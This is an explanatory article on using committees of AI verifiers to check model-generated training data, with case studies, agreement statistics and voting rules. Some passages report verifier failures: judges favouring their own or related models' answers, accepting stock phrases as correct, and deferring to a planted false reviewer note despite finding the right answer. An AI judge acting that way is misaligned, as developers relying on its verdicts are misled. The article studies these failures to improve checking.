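# Using model committees to verify generated training data and reasoning traces

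## What is checked before training, and by whom

Synthetic training data is text that an AI model writes and developers use to train a model, often a different one. It includes exam-style questions with answers, computer programs, worked solutions to mathematical problems and rewritten web pages. Language models make mistakes, and a model that trains on the mistakes may learn them, so many developers check the data first, increasingly with other models. The model that writes the data is the generator, and a model that judges it is a verifier. A committee is a group of verifiers that judge the same item separately, after which the developers combine their verdicts. Human experts often review only the items that the models cannot settle.

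### Why models write training data

The most obvious reason to generate training data is that the supply of good human writing no longer keeps pace with the amount of text developers can train on, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports training a family of open models on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Four of the six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. SYNTH, the corpus behind *It's All Training* (2026), is entirely synthetic and was generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

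Some kinds of text are also scarce unless models write them. People seldom write down every step of their thinking, so the K2 Team had models write out the reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. Labelling data costs money, too. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to check product listings at Amazon. They needed hundreds of labelled examples for every combination of product category, attribute and language, which comes to millions of annotations.

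### How generated data goes wrong

A label is the answer that a training example presents as correct, and it can be wrong. In the Amazon task, a model reads a product text and decides whether a claim about the product is correct, incorrect or unknown. For a laptop stand with a "Silver Finish", the claim that it is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and the claim that it weighs 1.2 kg is unknown because the text gives no weight. Scarinci and colleagues found 946 wrong labels among 12,726 generated examples. The "incorrect" labels had the highest error rate, at about a fifth.

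Sometimes the question itself is flawed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives the example of a Russian query that can mean either how many eggs crows lay or how long they sit on them. An answer about the number of eggs may be true and still teach a model to answer the wrong question. *ErrEval* (2026) lists other defects in generated questions, such as breaking off unfinished, contradicting the source passage or not matching the supplied answer.

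Generated text also contains invented facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a factual-error rate of 1.81% for real text, 8.65% for a synthetic set generated from more source text, and 15.09% for one generated from less.

The least visible fault is a bad step that still leads to the right answer. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same method turns 13/36 into 1/6, which is wrong. An outcome check, which looks only at the final answer, would pass the first calculation. Only a check of each step would reject it.

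How common these faults are depends on the field and the generator. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) asked a clinician to review 60 items from an early version of their medical training data. The clinician flagged 10 questions as ambiguous, 6 items for factual errors and 4 for invented content, and rejected 10 items outright. Only one person reviewed the items and the sample was small, so the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 28%.

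### One example and its three parts

Pan and Liew (2026), in *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, had the model GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about trading. One question describes a falling share price with a "bullish divergence" in the relative strength index (RSI), a gauge from 0 to 100 that compares recent gains with recent losses. In a bullish divergence, the price reaches a new low but the RSI does not, which hints that selling is weakening. The question asks for the most prudent action. GPT-4o supplied an answer and later wrote out the steps leading from the question to that answer. This reasoning trace, which is also used as training text, contains a summary of the market, the goal and constraints, an argument for the chosen option over the others, and finally a trading plan.

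| Part | What it holds here | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A falling price, the RSI signal and a set of possible actions | Whether any prices it quotes show the divergence | Whether it gives enough information to choose one action |
| Label | The option presented as most prudent | Whether it names one of the listed options | Whether that action really is the most prudent |
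| Trace | Four steps from market summary to trading plan | Arithmetic, such as the loss at a given exit price | Whether the reasons support the choice |

A check may cover only part of a training example. Pan and Liew had a committee of three models answer each question, which tested the question and the label. The committee didn't check the reasoning traces, which GPT-4o wrote afterwards, but people looked over 50 of them. The parts can also fail at very different rates. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 examples from GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable responses.

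Programs work best as checkers when a test can decide whether a solution is correct. *EVOSYN* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions: the test must accept or reject a given solution the same way every time, and someone must be able to write the test without already having a correct solution. Sorting a list meets both conditions, because a program can check that the output is in order and no items are missing. The trading question fails the first condition. Even the later share price would not show whether a trade was prudent, since a prudent trade can lose money.

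Tests can also be faulty. A test that every candidate solution passes can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones, and Du and colleagues discard problems whose tests produce no difference in ranking. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write programming tasks, solutions and test inputs, then ran all the candidate solutions on each input and took the most common output as correct. When people audited 150 of the tasks, 90.0% were well defined, and the chosen solutions and the test outputs were each correct 87.3% of the time, so running the code still left about one in eight of each wrong. Labels from a hand-written program can be even less reliable. *Reasoning Core* (2026) includes an audit of SynLogic, a collection of program-generated logic puzzles. For one puzzle type at its default settings, only 1 in 16 labels could be expected to satisfy every inequality shown.

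### Two ways for a check to fail

The K2 Team deliberately left most of its synthetic data unverified. It argues that every token is a label for the text before it, so "2+2=5" contains one wrong label among many good ones. Discarding a long solution because its final answer is wrong would also discard thousands of sound tokens. The team filtered out only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as truncated texts and endless loops.

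This seems reasonable for long documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it is less persuasive for a small set of questions with single-letter answers. Pan and Liew turned 980 training questions into about 27,800 examples by reordering the options and varying the numbers, so one wrong label would end up in about 28 examples. Still, the K2 Team is right that checking also discards some good data.

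A false acceptance is a wrong item that the check lets through. A false rejection is a right item that it throws out or flags. Take 1,000 examples of which 100 are wrong, and a verifier that catches 80% of the wrong ones while rejecting 5% of the right ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right examples | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong examples | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

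The share of wrong examples falls from 10% to 2.3% (20 of 875), but 36% of the examples the verifier rejects are good (45 of 125). This share is high even though the verifier rejects only 5% of good examples, because there are nine times as many good examples as wrong ones.

Real verifiers can be much more wasteful. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash over the 60 medical items their clinician had audited. It flagged 9 of the 10 items the clinician rejected, but also 17 of the 50 the clinician accepted, so about two thirds of its flags were on good items. It also did not reliably identify what was wrong, finding 3 of the 6 factual errors and 1 of the 4 inventions.

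### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Developers often sum up a verifier's performance in one number, the percentage of items on which its verdict matches a human's or the gold label, which is the label they treat as true for scoring. The verifier in the table scores 93.5%, from 855 correct acceptances and 80 correct rejections. A verifier that accepted every item would score 90% without catching any errors.

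Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, 90% of the items are right and the verifier accepts 87.5%. If its verdicts were unrelated to the truth, it would still correctly accept 78.75% of items (0.9 × 0.875) and correctly reject 1.25% (0.1 × 0.125), for a chance agreement of 80%. Its actual agreement is 93.5%, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.68. For the verifier that accepts everything, chance agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is 0.

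Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), pairs of experts agreed 99.0% of the time on one question about model answers, but their average kappa was only 0.17. One label covered 99.3% of the items, so they would have agreed about 98.6% of the time by chance. Kappa can also be negative. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 alongside 78.6% exact agreement.

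Kappa can fall when errors become rarer, even if the verifier has not changed, so such figures do not prove that the raters were bad. Suppose the generator improves until only 100 examples in 10,000 are wrong, while the verifier stays as good as before. Agreement rises to 94.9%, but kappa drops to 0.22. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to using kappa to choose model judges partly for this reason. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right items accepted and the share of wrong items caught. It stays at 87.5% in both cases, and the verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. Balanced accuracy does not show which of the two error rates is higher, so the two rates are worth reporting separately.

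Comparing agreement with kappa also requires care. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The agreement rate also excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

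### From several people to several models

Researchers gave the same item to several human annotators long before language models existed, because individuals make mistakes and have biases. Rejection sampling, which systems such as STaR (2022) applied to model-written reasoning, doesn't need a second judge. A model attempts a question whose answer is known, and the developers keep only the attempts that reach that answer. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues still use this method. They let their answering model try each multiple-choice question eight times and drop the 7.7% to 8.4% of questions on which it never reaches the labeled answer. However, the same model wrote the labels for the synthetic questions, so for those the check mostly measures whether the model's answers are consistent.

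Using a single model as a judge became popular in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. GPT-4 judged mathematics poorly, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but giving it a reference solution cut that to 3. In at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) applied model judgement to training data, using a model's scores to decide which candidate examples to keep.

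In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) pooled the verdicts of a panel of three small models from different companies. On one set of factual questions, the panel reached a kappa of 0.763 with human graders, against 0.627 for GPT-4 alone, at a seventh of the cost or less. This comparison somewhat overstates the panel's advantage, because telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725, and on another dataset one member alone did slightly better than the panel. The panel also had a reference answer, whereas a committee checking new training data often has only the generator's label, which may itself be wrong.

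Scarinci and colleagues' committee works under that harder condition. Seven models, each with three different prompts, give 21 verdicts on every product claim, and the majority agrees with the final labels 95.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. No label covers even half of the items, so chance agreement is only about 39%. The 95.0% is still generous, because experts decided only the 1,416 cases in which the majority contradicted the generator. The other 11,310 counted as correct because the two agreed, and when an expert looked at 400 of those, 12 were wrong. Models also tend to share mistakes, so 21 verdicts carry much less information than 21 independent ones would. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that when any filter relies on models to score data, their biases can pass into the data they select.

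## Choosing the verifiers and setting their task

Voting can't correct a mistake that most of a committee's members share, so much of the committee's value depends on what the developers decide before any model votes: which models to use, what to show them, what to ask for and what to let them look up.

### Different developers or different prompts

To get three verdicts on each item, a developer can ask three models the same question or ask one model in three different ways. Scarinci and colleagues compared the two approaches on their Amazon product claims. They used seven models, each from a different developer, and three prompts: a plain instruction, a structured version with examples, and a version that gave the model a role and a set of guidelines.

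| Committee | Verdicts per item | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% | (only one such committee) |

Mixing developers removed nearly a fifth of the errors for the same number of calls. The reference labels slightly favour mixed committees because the full committee had endorsed most of them. But only about 2% of the labels are likely to be wrong, so this probably explains little of the gap.

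The choice of models also matters. Single verifiers ranged from 76.3% to 92.1% in accuracy, and the best was slightly more accurate than the average three-model committee, so a poorly chosen committee can be worse than one good model. Scarinci and colleagues required each model to average at least 70% on LiveBench, a general benchmark, pass an internal test of the task, answer repeated prompts consistently and keep to the output format. A verifier with 76.3% accuracy still met these requirements, which suggests that they were not very strict.

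### Distance from the generator

Pan and Liew generated their trading questions with GPT-4o, so they chose verifiers from three other developers: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout. The broadest evidence for using a different developer's models comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), in which Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models as both solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks with known answers. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that were right before checking. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, checking raised that share from 90% to 97.7%, a gain of 7.7 points. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the verifier came from a different model family (a line of related models), smaller gains within a family, and the smallest when a model checked its own work.

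Using a stronger model doesn't solve this, because better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers, even though they were better at checking answers from other model families. One possible reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work as they write, so they have already missed any error that remains. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

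Having different developers is only a rough sign that two models reason differently, though. Even across model families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on questions about medical images. Six small open models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when it was the verifier's own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

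Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four families choose between pairs of answers, with no model judging its own text. Every family favored its relatives, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Because a good model wins many comparisons whoever judges, the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. A naive calculation would have missed the bias in the weakest family and exaggerated it in the strongest. Familiarity may explain part of the bias. Each token of a relative's text was about twice as predictable to the judge, and controlling for predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61%.

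Precise criteria do not remove self-preference bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges yes/no criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

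It isn't clear how much of this is favouritism. A model would probably judge anyone's answers badly on the questions it got wrong itself. After correcting for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that only 51% of the examples in earlier work remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, but this may not fully deal with the objection. For someone filtering data, the cause matters less than the result, since the generator is a poor checker of its own mistakes either way, but the cause does affect the remedy. Hiding which model wrote an answer can't help a verifier that lacks the knowledge to spot the error, while using a model with different knowledge might.

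Pan and Liew also used older models as verifiers, to keep some distance between the committee and the models they would later test. This matters because a judge can favour models trained on data from related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures this bias and reports an average score of 8.9% when judge and generator belong to the same series, against 2.8% when they do not. Their separation was incomplete, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped to set the labels and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the models Pan and Liew tested.

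### Answering blind or judging a shown answer

A verifier can answer the question without seeing the generator's label, and a program then compares its answer with the label. Alternatively, the verifier can see the label and judge whether it is right. Pan and Liew used the first method. Scarinci and colleagues in effect did too, since their verifiers saw the product text and the claim but not the generator's label.

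The main risk of showing the verifier an answer is that it will accept a wrong one. Jin and colleagues' models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers when asked whether those answers were correct. Some verifiers even accept answers with no content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

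In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong reference solution affects marking. Five models marked the same 1,151 physics answers under three conditions: with no reference solution, with the correct one, and with one that the experimenters had corrupted, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying a value by ten. The figures below give the average error as a share of the available marks.

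| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Average of five models' marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Averaging the models' marks gave little protection, because the false solution biased all five in the same direction. In many of the worst errors, the models gave correct answers almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. The prompt told the models to mark strictly against the solution they were given, so some of these errors came from following instructions rather than from poor judgement. But a developer who gives verifiers the generator's label as the reference is giving much the same instruction. If the label is wrong, the committee may reject a sound reasoning trace for disagreeing with it.

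Other information in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Adding a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. This is a good reason to keep earlier verdicts and reviewers' comments out of a verifier's prompt.

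Blind answering works poorly for open-ended questions, where two good answers may look nothing alike. A verifier that can't solve the problem will also reject good labels. If the verifier is the same model as the generator, hiding the answer helps little. When Jin and colleagues' models tried again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

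Showing verifiers the answer makes more sense when checking it is much easier than finding it, as with a completed Sudoku. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on logic and mathematics than on factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

Jin and colleagues propose a compromise called MirageCheck. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. For instance, if one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model answers this without seeing either earlier answer, and a final step decides which of the two the observation supports. MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the strongest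 method that hid the answer. In an earlier trial of the idea, the narrow question caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

### The form of the verdict

Pan and Liew asked each verifier to choose an option, give a brief reason and flag any suspected factual error. They told the verifiers to return UNCERTAIN instead of guessing if the question didn't contain enough information.

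The choice is easy to compare with the label. The flag can catch faults that the choice wouldn't reveal. For example, if the trading question misdescribed the RSI, all three models might still pick the same option. Allowing UNCERTAIN as an answer reduces lucky agreement, since a model guessing among four options will match the label a quarter of the time and appear to confirm it. The stated reason can help an expert who later has to settle the item.

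An "uncertain" answer needs a clear meaning, though. Scarinci and colleagues' verifiers could return UNKNOWN, which was meant to show that the product text did not settle the claim. Verifiers also seem to have used it as a hedge, and the software recorded it whenever a call failed or a response was unreadable. Separate codes for these three cases would have been easy to add. When an expert audited accepted labels, UNKNOWN had the highest error rate, at 5.0% against 2.2% for "correct", but that is only 8 errors against 4, so the difference could be chance.

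The order in which a verifier gives its label and its reasoning may also matter. Most of Scarinci and colleagues' verifiers gave the label on the first line and the reason below it. Unless a model has reasoned beforehand, a reason written after the label can only justify it. Lu and colleagues asked for the reasoning first. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its marking errors, but a version of DeepSeek built to reason before answering showed no comparable improvement and in some conditions did worse than the baseline. Asking for the reasoning first is probably a sensible default, but its benefit is worth testing on the task in question.

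When a verifier picks the better of two generated answers, the order in which it sees them can affect its choice. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the judge changed its choice in 55.4% of cases. For Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%. These are older open models, and newer ones may be more consistent. Asking in both orders and counting reversals as ties cancels a pure position effect, but it doubles the number of calls and discards any real preference in the reversed pairs.

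### What a verifier can look up

In fields such as medicine, a verifier that relies on memory may approve a false claim because it learned the same falsehood. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, built Med-TIV, a verifier that searches medical textbooks and research abstracts while it checks a reasoning trace. It writes a query, reads the passages it retrieves, and decides whether to search again. It then writes a critique and gives a verdict on whether the trace contains an error. Earlier medical verifiers typically retrieved documents only once, at the start, so they could not search again if a question arose later.

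Zhang and colleagues trained Med-TIV from open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that earn a reward. An attempt earned the full reward if its verdict matched the known label for the whole trace and its output had the right format, so nobody had to label individual steps. Each round used 20,000 traces, half of them correct and half incorrect. The model judged each trace eight times, and the researchers dropped a trace when all eight attempts earned the same reward, because the model could learn nothing from it.

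In the main test, a generator wrote up to 32 traces for each medical exam question. Med-TIV discarded the traces it judged wrong, and the most common answer among the rest became the final answer. The table gives accuracy on MedQA, a set of such questions.

| Generator | Single answer | Plain majority of its answers | Majority after Med-TIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
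| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

Med-TIV helped the weakest generator a great deal, but for the 32-billion-parameter model it added only 0.7 points to a plain majority vote. Search accounted for only a small part of the improvement. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, a verifier trained without search raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search brought it to 70.5%. Search might matter more for recent treatments or rare diseases than for exam questions, but the reference texts are also likely to have gaps on those treatments and diseases.

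Zhang and colleagues used the verifier to select answers, not to filter training data, and accuracy after a vote does not show how many wrong traces the verifier accepts. Brown and colleagues' results also suggest that a verifier may not follow the evidence it finds. Their two Claude judges were more likely to give in to the false note in runs where they investigated for longer.

### Voters or specialists

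The verifiers so far all do the same job, but a developer can also divide the work. Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder (2025), in *The AI Committee*, did this for data that AI agents had collected from web pages, such as the dates and places of natural disasters. Despite its name, the system is closer to a production line than to a group of voters:

1. One agent reads ten sample rows and writes rules for the dataset, including mistakes to avoid.
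2. Another rejects rows that are off topic, before the system spends money on reading web pages.
3. A source checker rates the reliability of the website, and a fact checker compares the row with the text of the page.
4. A fixed program, not a model, rejects the row if the page does not support it or the source is unreliable.
5. A repair agent tries to correct each rejected row, and an auditor checks the correction. Another agent looks for further valid entries on the same page.
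6. The system standardises formats, removes duplicates and checks for missing or absurd values.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested it on three datasets, with 303 starting rows in total, that three public health researchers had annotated. Precision here is the share of output rows that are correct, recall is the share of rows in the human-cleaned data that the system delivers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

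| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Committee with GPT-4o mini | 92.7% | 78.7% | 85.1 | $0.30 |
| AI Committee with GPT-5 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 79.7 | $6.40 |
| Single GPT-5 agent | 89.5% | 58.9% | 71.0 | $4.95 |
| Hand-written rules | 92.4% | 58.2% | 71.4 | not given |

The headline improvement of 14.1 points compares GPT-4o mini in the full system with a single GPT-5 agent, so it combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of changing the model. With GPT-5 in both, the improvement is 8.7 points, which is still substantial. Vallabhaneni and colleagues had refined their prompts on GPT-4o mini, so its higher score in the full system doesn't show that it is the better checker.

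Removing the formatting agent lowered F1 by 28.2 points, more than any other change to the system. Removing the relevance check lowered it by 12.0 points, removing repair by 6.4, and removing the fact checker by only 1.3, perhaps because later stages made up for its absence. Using a cut-down fact checker lowered F1 by 11.8 points, far more than removing it entirely.

A production line also rejects good items more easily than a vote does, because one mistaken objection is enough to reject an item. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of good items independently, together they reject about 14%. Repair helps reduce this loss. Removing the repair agent raised precision from 92.7% to 95.9% but lowered recall from 78.7% to 66.7%. Specialists make sense when the parts of the job need different evidence, such as the reputation of a website and the wording of a page. If every verifier would need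 the same evidence, dividing the work means that no other verifier checks for a specialist's mistakes.

### A test with planted errors

Developers can test any committee design on items with known errors before they trust it with new data. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, did this for its "autoraters", which check expert-level reasoning problems and their solutions. Two models solve the problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, they debate, and a third model gives the verdict. One version used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters with o3 as the judge, and another used smaller open models.

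Scale needed wrong answers that were hard to spot. For two public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, it had a group of models write plausible wrong answers with supporting reasoning. For a private set of more than 500 problems, it used real mistakes by human contributors, which reviewers had already identified. It then balanced every set so that half the answers were right.

Scale put catching wrong answers ahead of keeping right ones. On its most advanced dataset, the debate caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. Across the test sets, the share of right answers wrongly flagged rose by an average of 29 percentage points. Scale considers this tradeoff worthwhile, but reports only the increase, not the false rejection rate itself. That rate can be very high even in a verifier that seems strict and reliable. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test on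 planted errors in which one mathematics verifier accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

A balanced test also makes the trade look better than it would be in practice. As a rough illustration, take 1,000 items, a 59-point rise in errors caught and a 29-point rise in false flags:

| Items that are wrong | Extra wrong items caught | Extra good items flagged |
|---|---|---|
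| 500 of 1,000 (as in the test) | 295 | 145 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 59 | 261 |

The second row is probably closer to Scale's real work, where final human reviewers had been flagging about 9% of items. Adding the debate before that last review cut the figure to 1%. Whether this justifies the extra flags depends on what happens to flagged items. The extra flags take up an expert's time if an expert reviews them, but good data is lost if the system deletes them.

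The planted errors should also resemble those the committee will check for in practice. Human slips and deliberately corrupted answers may be easier to detect than a generator's own mistakes, especially if the generator is related to a verifier. A fairer test would therefore include answers from the generator that experts have confirmed are wrong.

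## Turning verdicts into decisions about each example

After the verifiers judge an item, the developers must decide whether to keep it, relabel it, discard it or send it to an expert. The same verdicts can lead to very different datasets, depending on the rule the developers use.

### Majority and unanimity

The simplest rule accepts an item when most of the verifiers accept it, and a stricter one accepts it only when all of them do. The next example uses three verifiers that each accept 20% of wrong items and reject 5% of right ones, like the single verifier in the earlier example. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that their mistakes are independent, although real verifiers share many mistakes.

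A majority accepts a wrong item if two or all three of the verifiers miss the error. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. A majority rejects a right item with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. If acceptance has to be unanimous, a wrong item is accepted only when all three verifiers miss the error (0.2³, or 0.8%). But a single mistaken objection is then enough to reject a right item, which happens 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

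The table applies these rates to 1,000 items of which 100 are wrong.

| Rule for accepting an item | Wrong items accepted | Right items rejected | Share of accepted items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier accepts it | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| At least two of three accept it | 10 | 7 | 1.2% |
| All three accept it | 1 | 128 | 0.1% |
| At least one of three accepts it | 49 | 0 | 5.1% |

If verifiers make independent errors, a majority vote of three removes more wrong items and keeps more right ones than a single verifier. Requiring all three to accept an item removes about 10 more wrong items than a majority vote, but also discards about 122 more right ones. This may be worthwhile if the generator can easily write replacements, but may not be if each item took an expert an hour.

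*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011) derives the same formulas for groups of small classifiers that filter a training set. It recommends a majority filter when data is plentiful and a "consensus" filter when it is scarce. The consensus filter discards an item only if every classifier rejects it, so it corresponds to the last row of the table and is the opposite of unanimous acceptance. Its purpose is to protect exceptions, which are unusual examples that are correctly labelled but look mislabelled. An exception is kept if even one classifier has learned to recognise it.

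### Setting a threshold

With more verifiers, developers can put the threshold anywhere between these extremes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the committee caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

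The veto is an improvement, but it still misses more than two thirds of the errors. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so in 1,000 comments the veto would catch 23 of the 75 bad ones and reject about 42 good ones. A better threshold can't help much when the verifiers rarely detect errors.

The rule also has to cover missing votes. In Jain and colleagues' data, 9.7% of the judges' outputs contained no usable verdict. A missing vote counts against an item that needs ten votes in favour, but counts as no objection under a four-vote veto, so the veto was much less sensitive to formatting failures.

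Choosing a threshold requires some items with known answers. Jain and colleagues, for example, needed human labels to find that four votes worked best. A threshold tends to perform better on the items used to choose it than on new ones, so *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, chose its thresholds on 200 items and fixed them before testing on 1,000 others.

A threshold can also apply to one model's confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) has a cheaper model judge first and passes an item to a stronger model only when the cheaper one is not confident enough. The developer chooses a level of agreement with people, and the method sets the confidence thresholds to guarantee it. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement when it had to judge every item, while the combined system guaranteed more than 80% and judged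 almost 80% of the items. For training data, the remaining items would need an expert or have to be thrown away. The guarantee also depends on new items resembling the ones used to set the thresholds, and they may not if the developer changes the generator.

### Three outcomes for 1,400 trading questions

Pan and Liew had their three verifiers answer 1,400 of GPT-4o's questions blind. GPT-4o had based 1,000 of them on ten textbooks and 400 on about 15 years of S&P 500 share data. A simple rule then sorted the questions into three groups:

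1. On 1,139 questions (81.4%) all three verifiers agreed, and Pan and Liew kept these as high-confidence labels.
2. On 158 questions (11.3%) two of the three agreed, and their answer replaced GPT-4o's label.
3. On the other 103 questions (7.4%) there was no agreement, so experts reviewed them. They reached consensus on 96 after clarifying the wording and correcting facts, and simplified the remaining 7.

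Pan and Liew didn't discard any questions. The experts revised all 103 questions they received, which suggests that a three-way split often indicated a badly written question as well as a doubtful label. A new label alone would not have fixed the badly written questions.

The rule for two-to-one votes is the weakest part. Suppose two verifiers choose option A while the third chooses option B, which is also GPT-4o's answer. The four models are split two against two, but the rule changes the label to A. There is some reason to give the generator's vote less weight, but an even split is weak evidence for changing a label without an expert. Pan and Liew do not report how many of the 158 labels changed, or how many of the changes were right. Their later audit covered 30 random items, which would include only three or four from this group. They also don't explain what happened when all three verifiers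 agreed on an answer different from GPT-4o's.

### SynthAVE's 1,416 contested labels

Scarinci and colleagues had a much larger committee but were more cautious about changing labels. With 21 verdicts on each of the 12,726 product items, or 267,246 in total, they proceeded as follows:

1. The most common verdict became the committee's answer, even if it had less than half of the votes. Ties affected well under 1% of items and went to the answer supported by the most accurate of the tied judges.
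2. The committee's answer matched the generator's label on 11,310 items (88.9%), and the pipeline accepted these without human review.
3. The other 1,416 items (11.1%) went to an expert, who set the final label. This group also included a small number of items for which the generator had failed to produce a usable label.

The model calls cost $290.50, or about 2.3 cents per item, not including the expert's time. Scarinci and colleagues put ordinary human annotation at 10 to 50 cents per label, and at that rate the 1,416 reviews would add between $142 and $708. Human review could therefore cost more than all 267,246 model calls, even though it covers only a ninth of the items.

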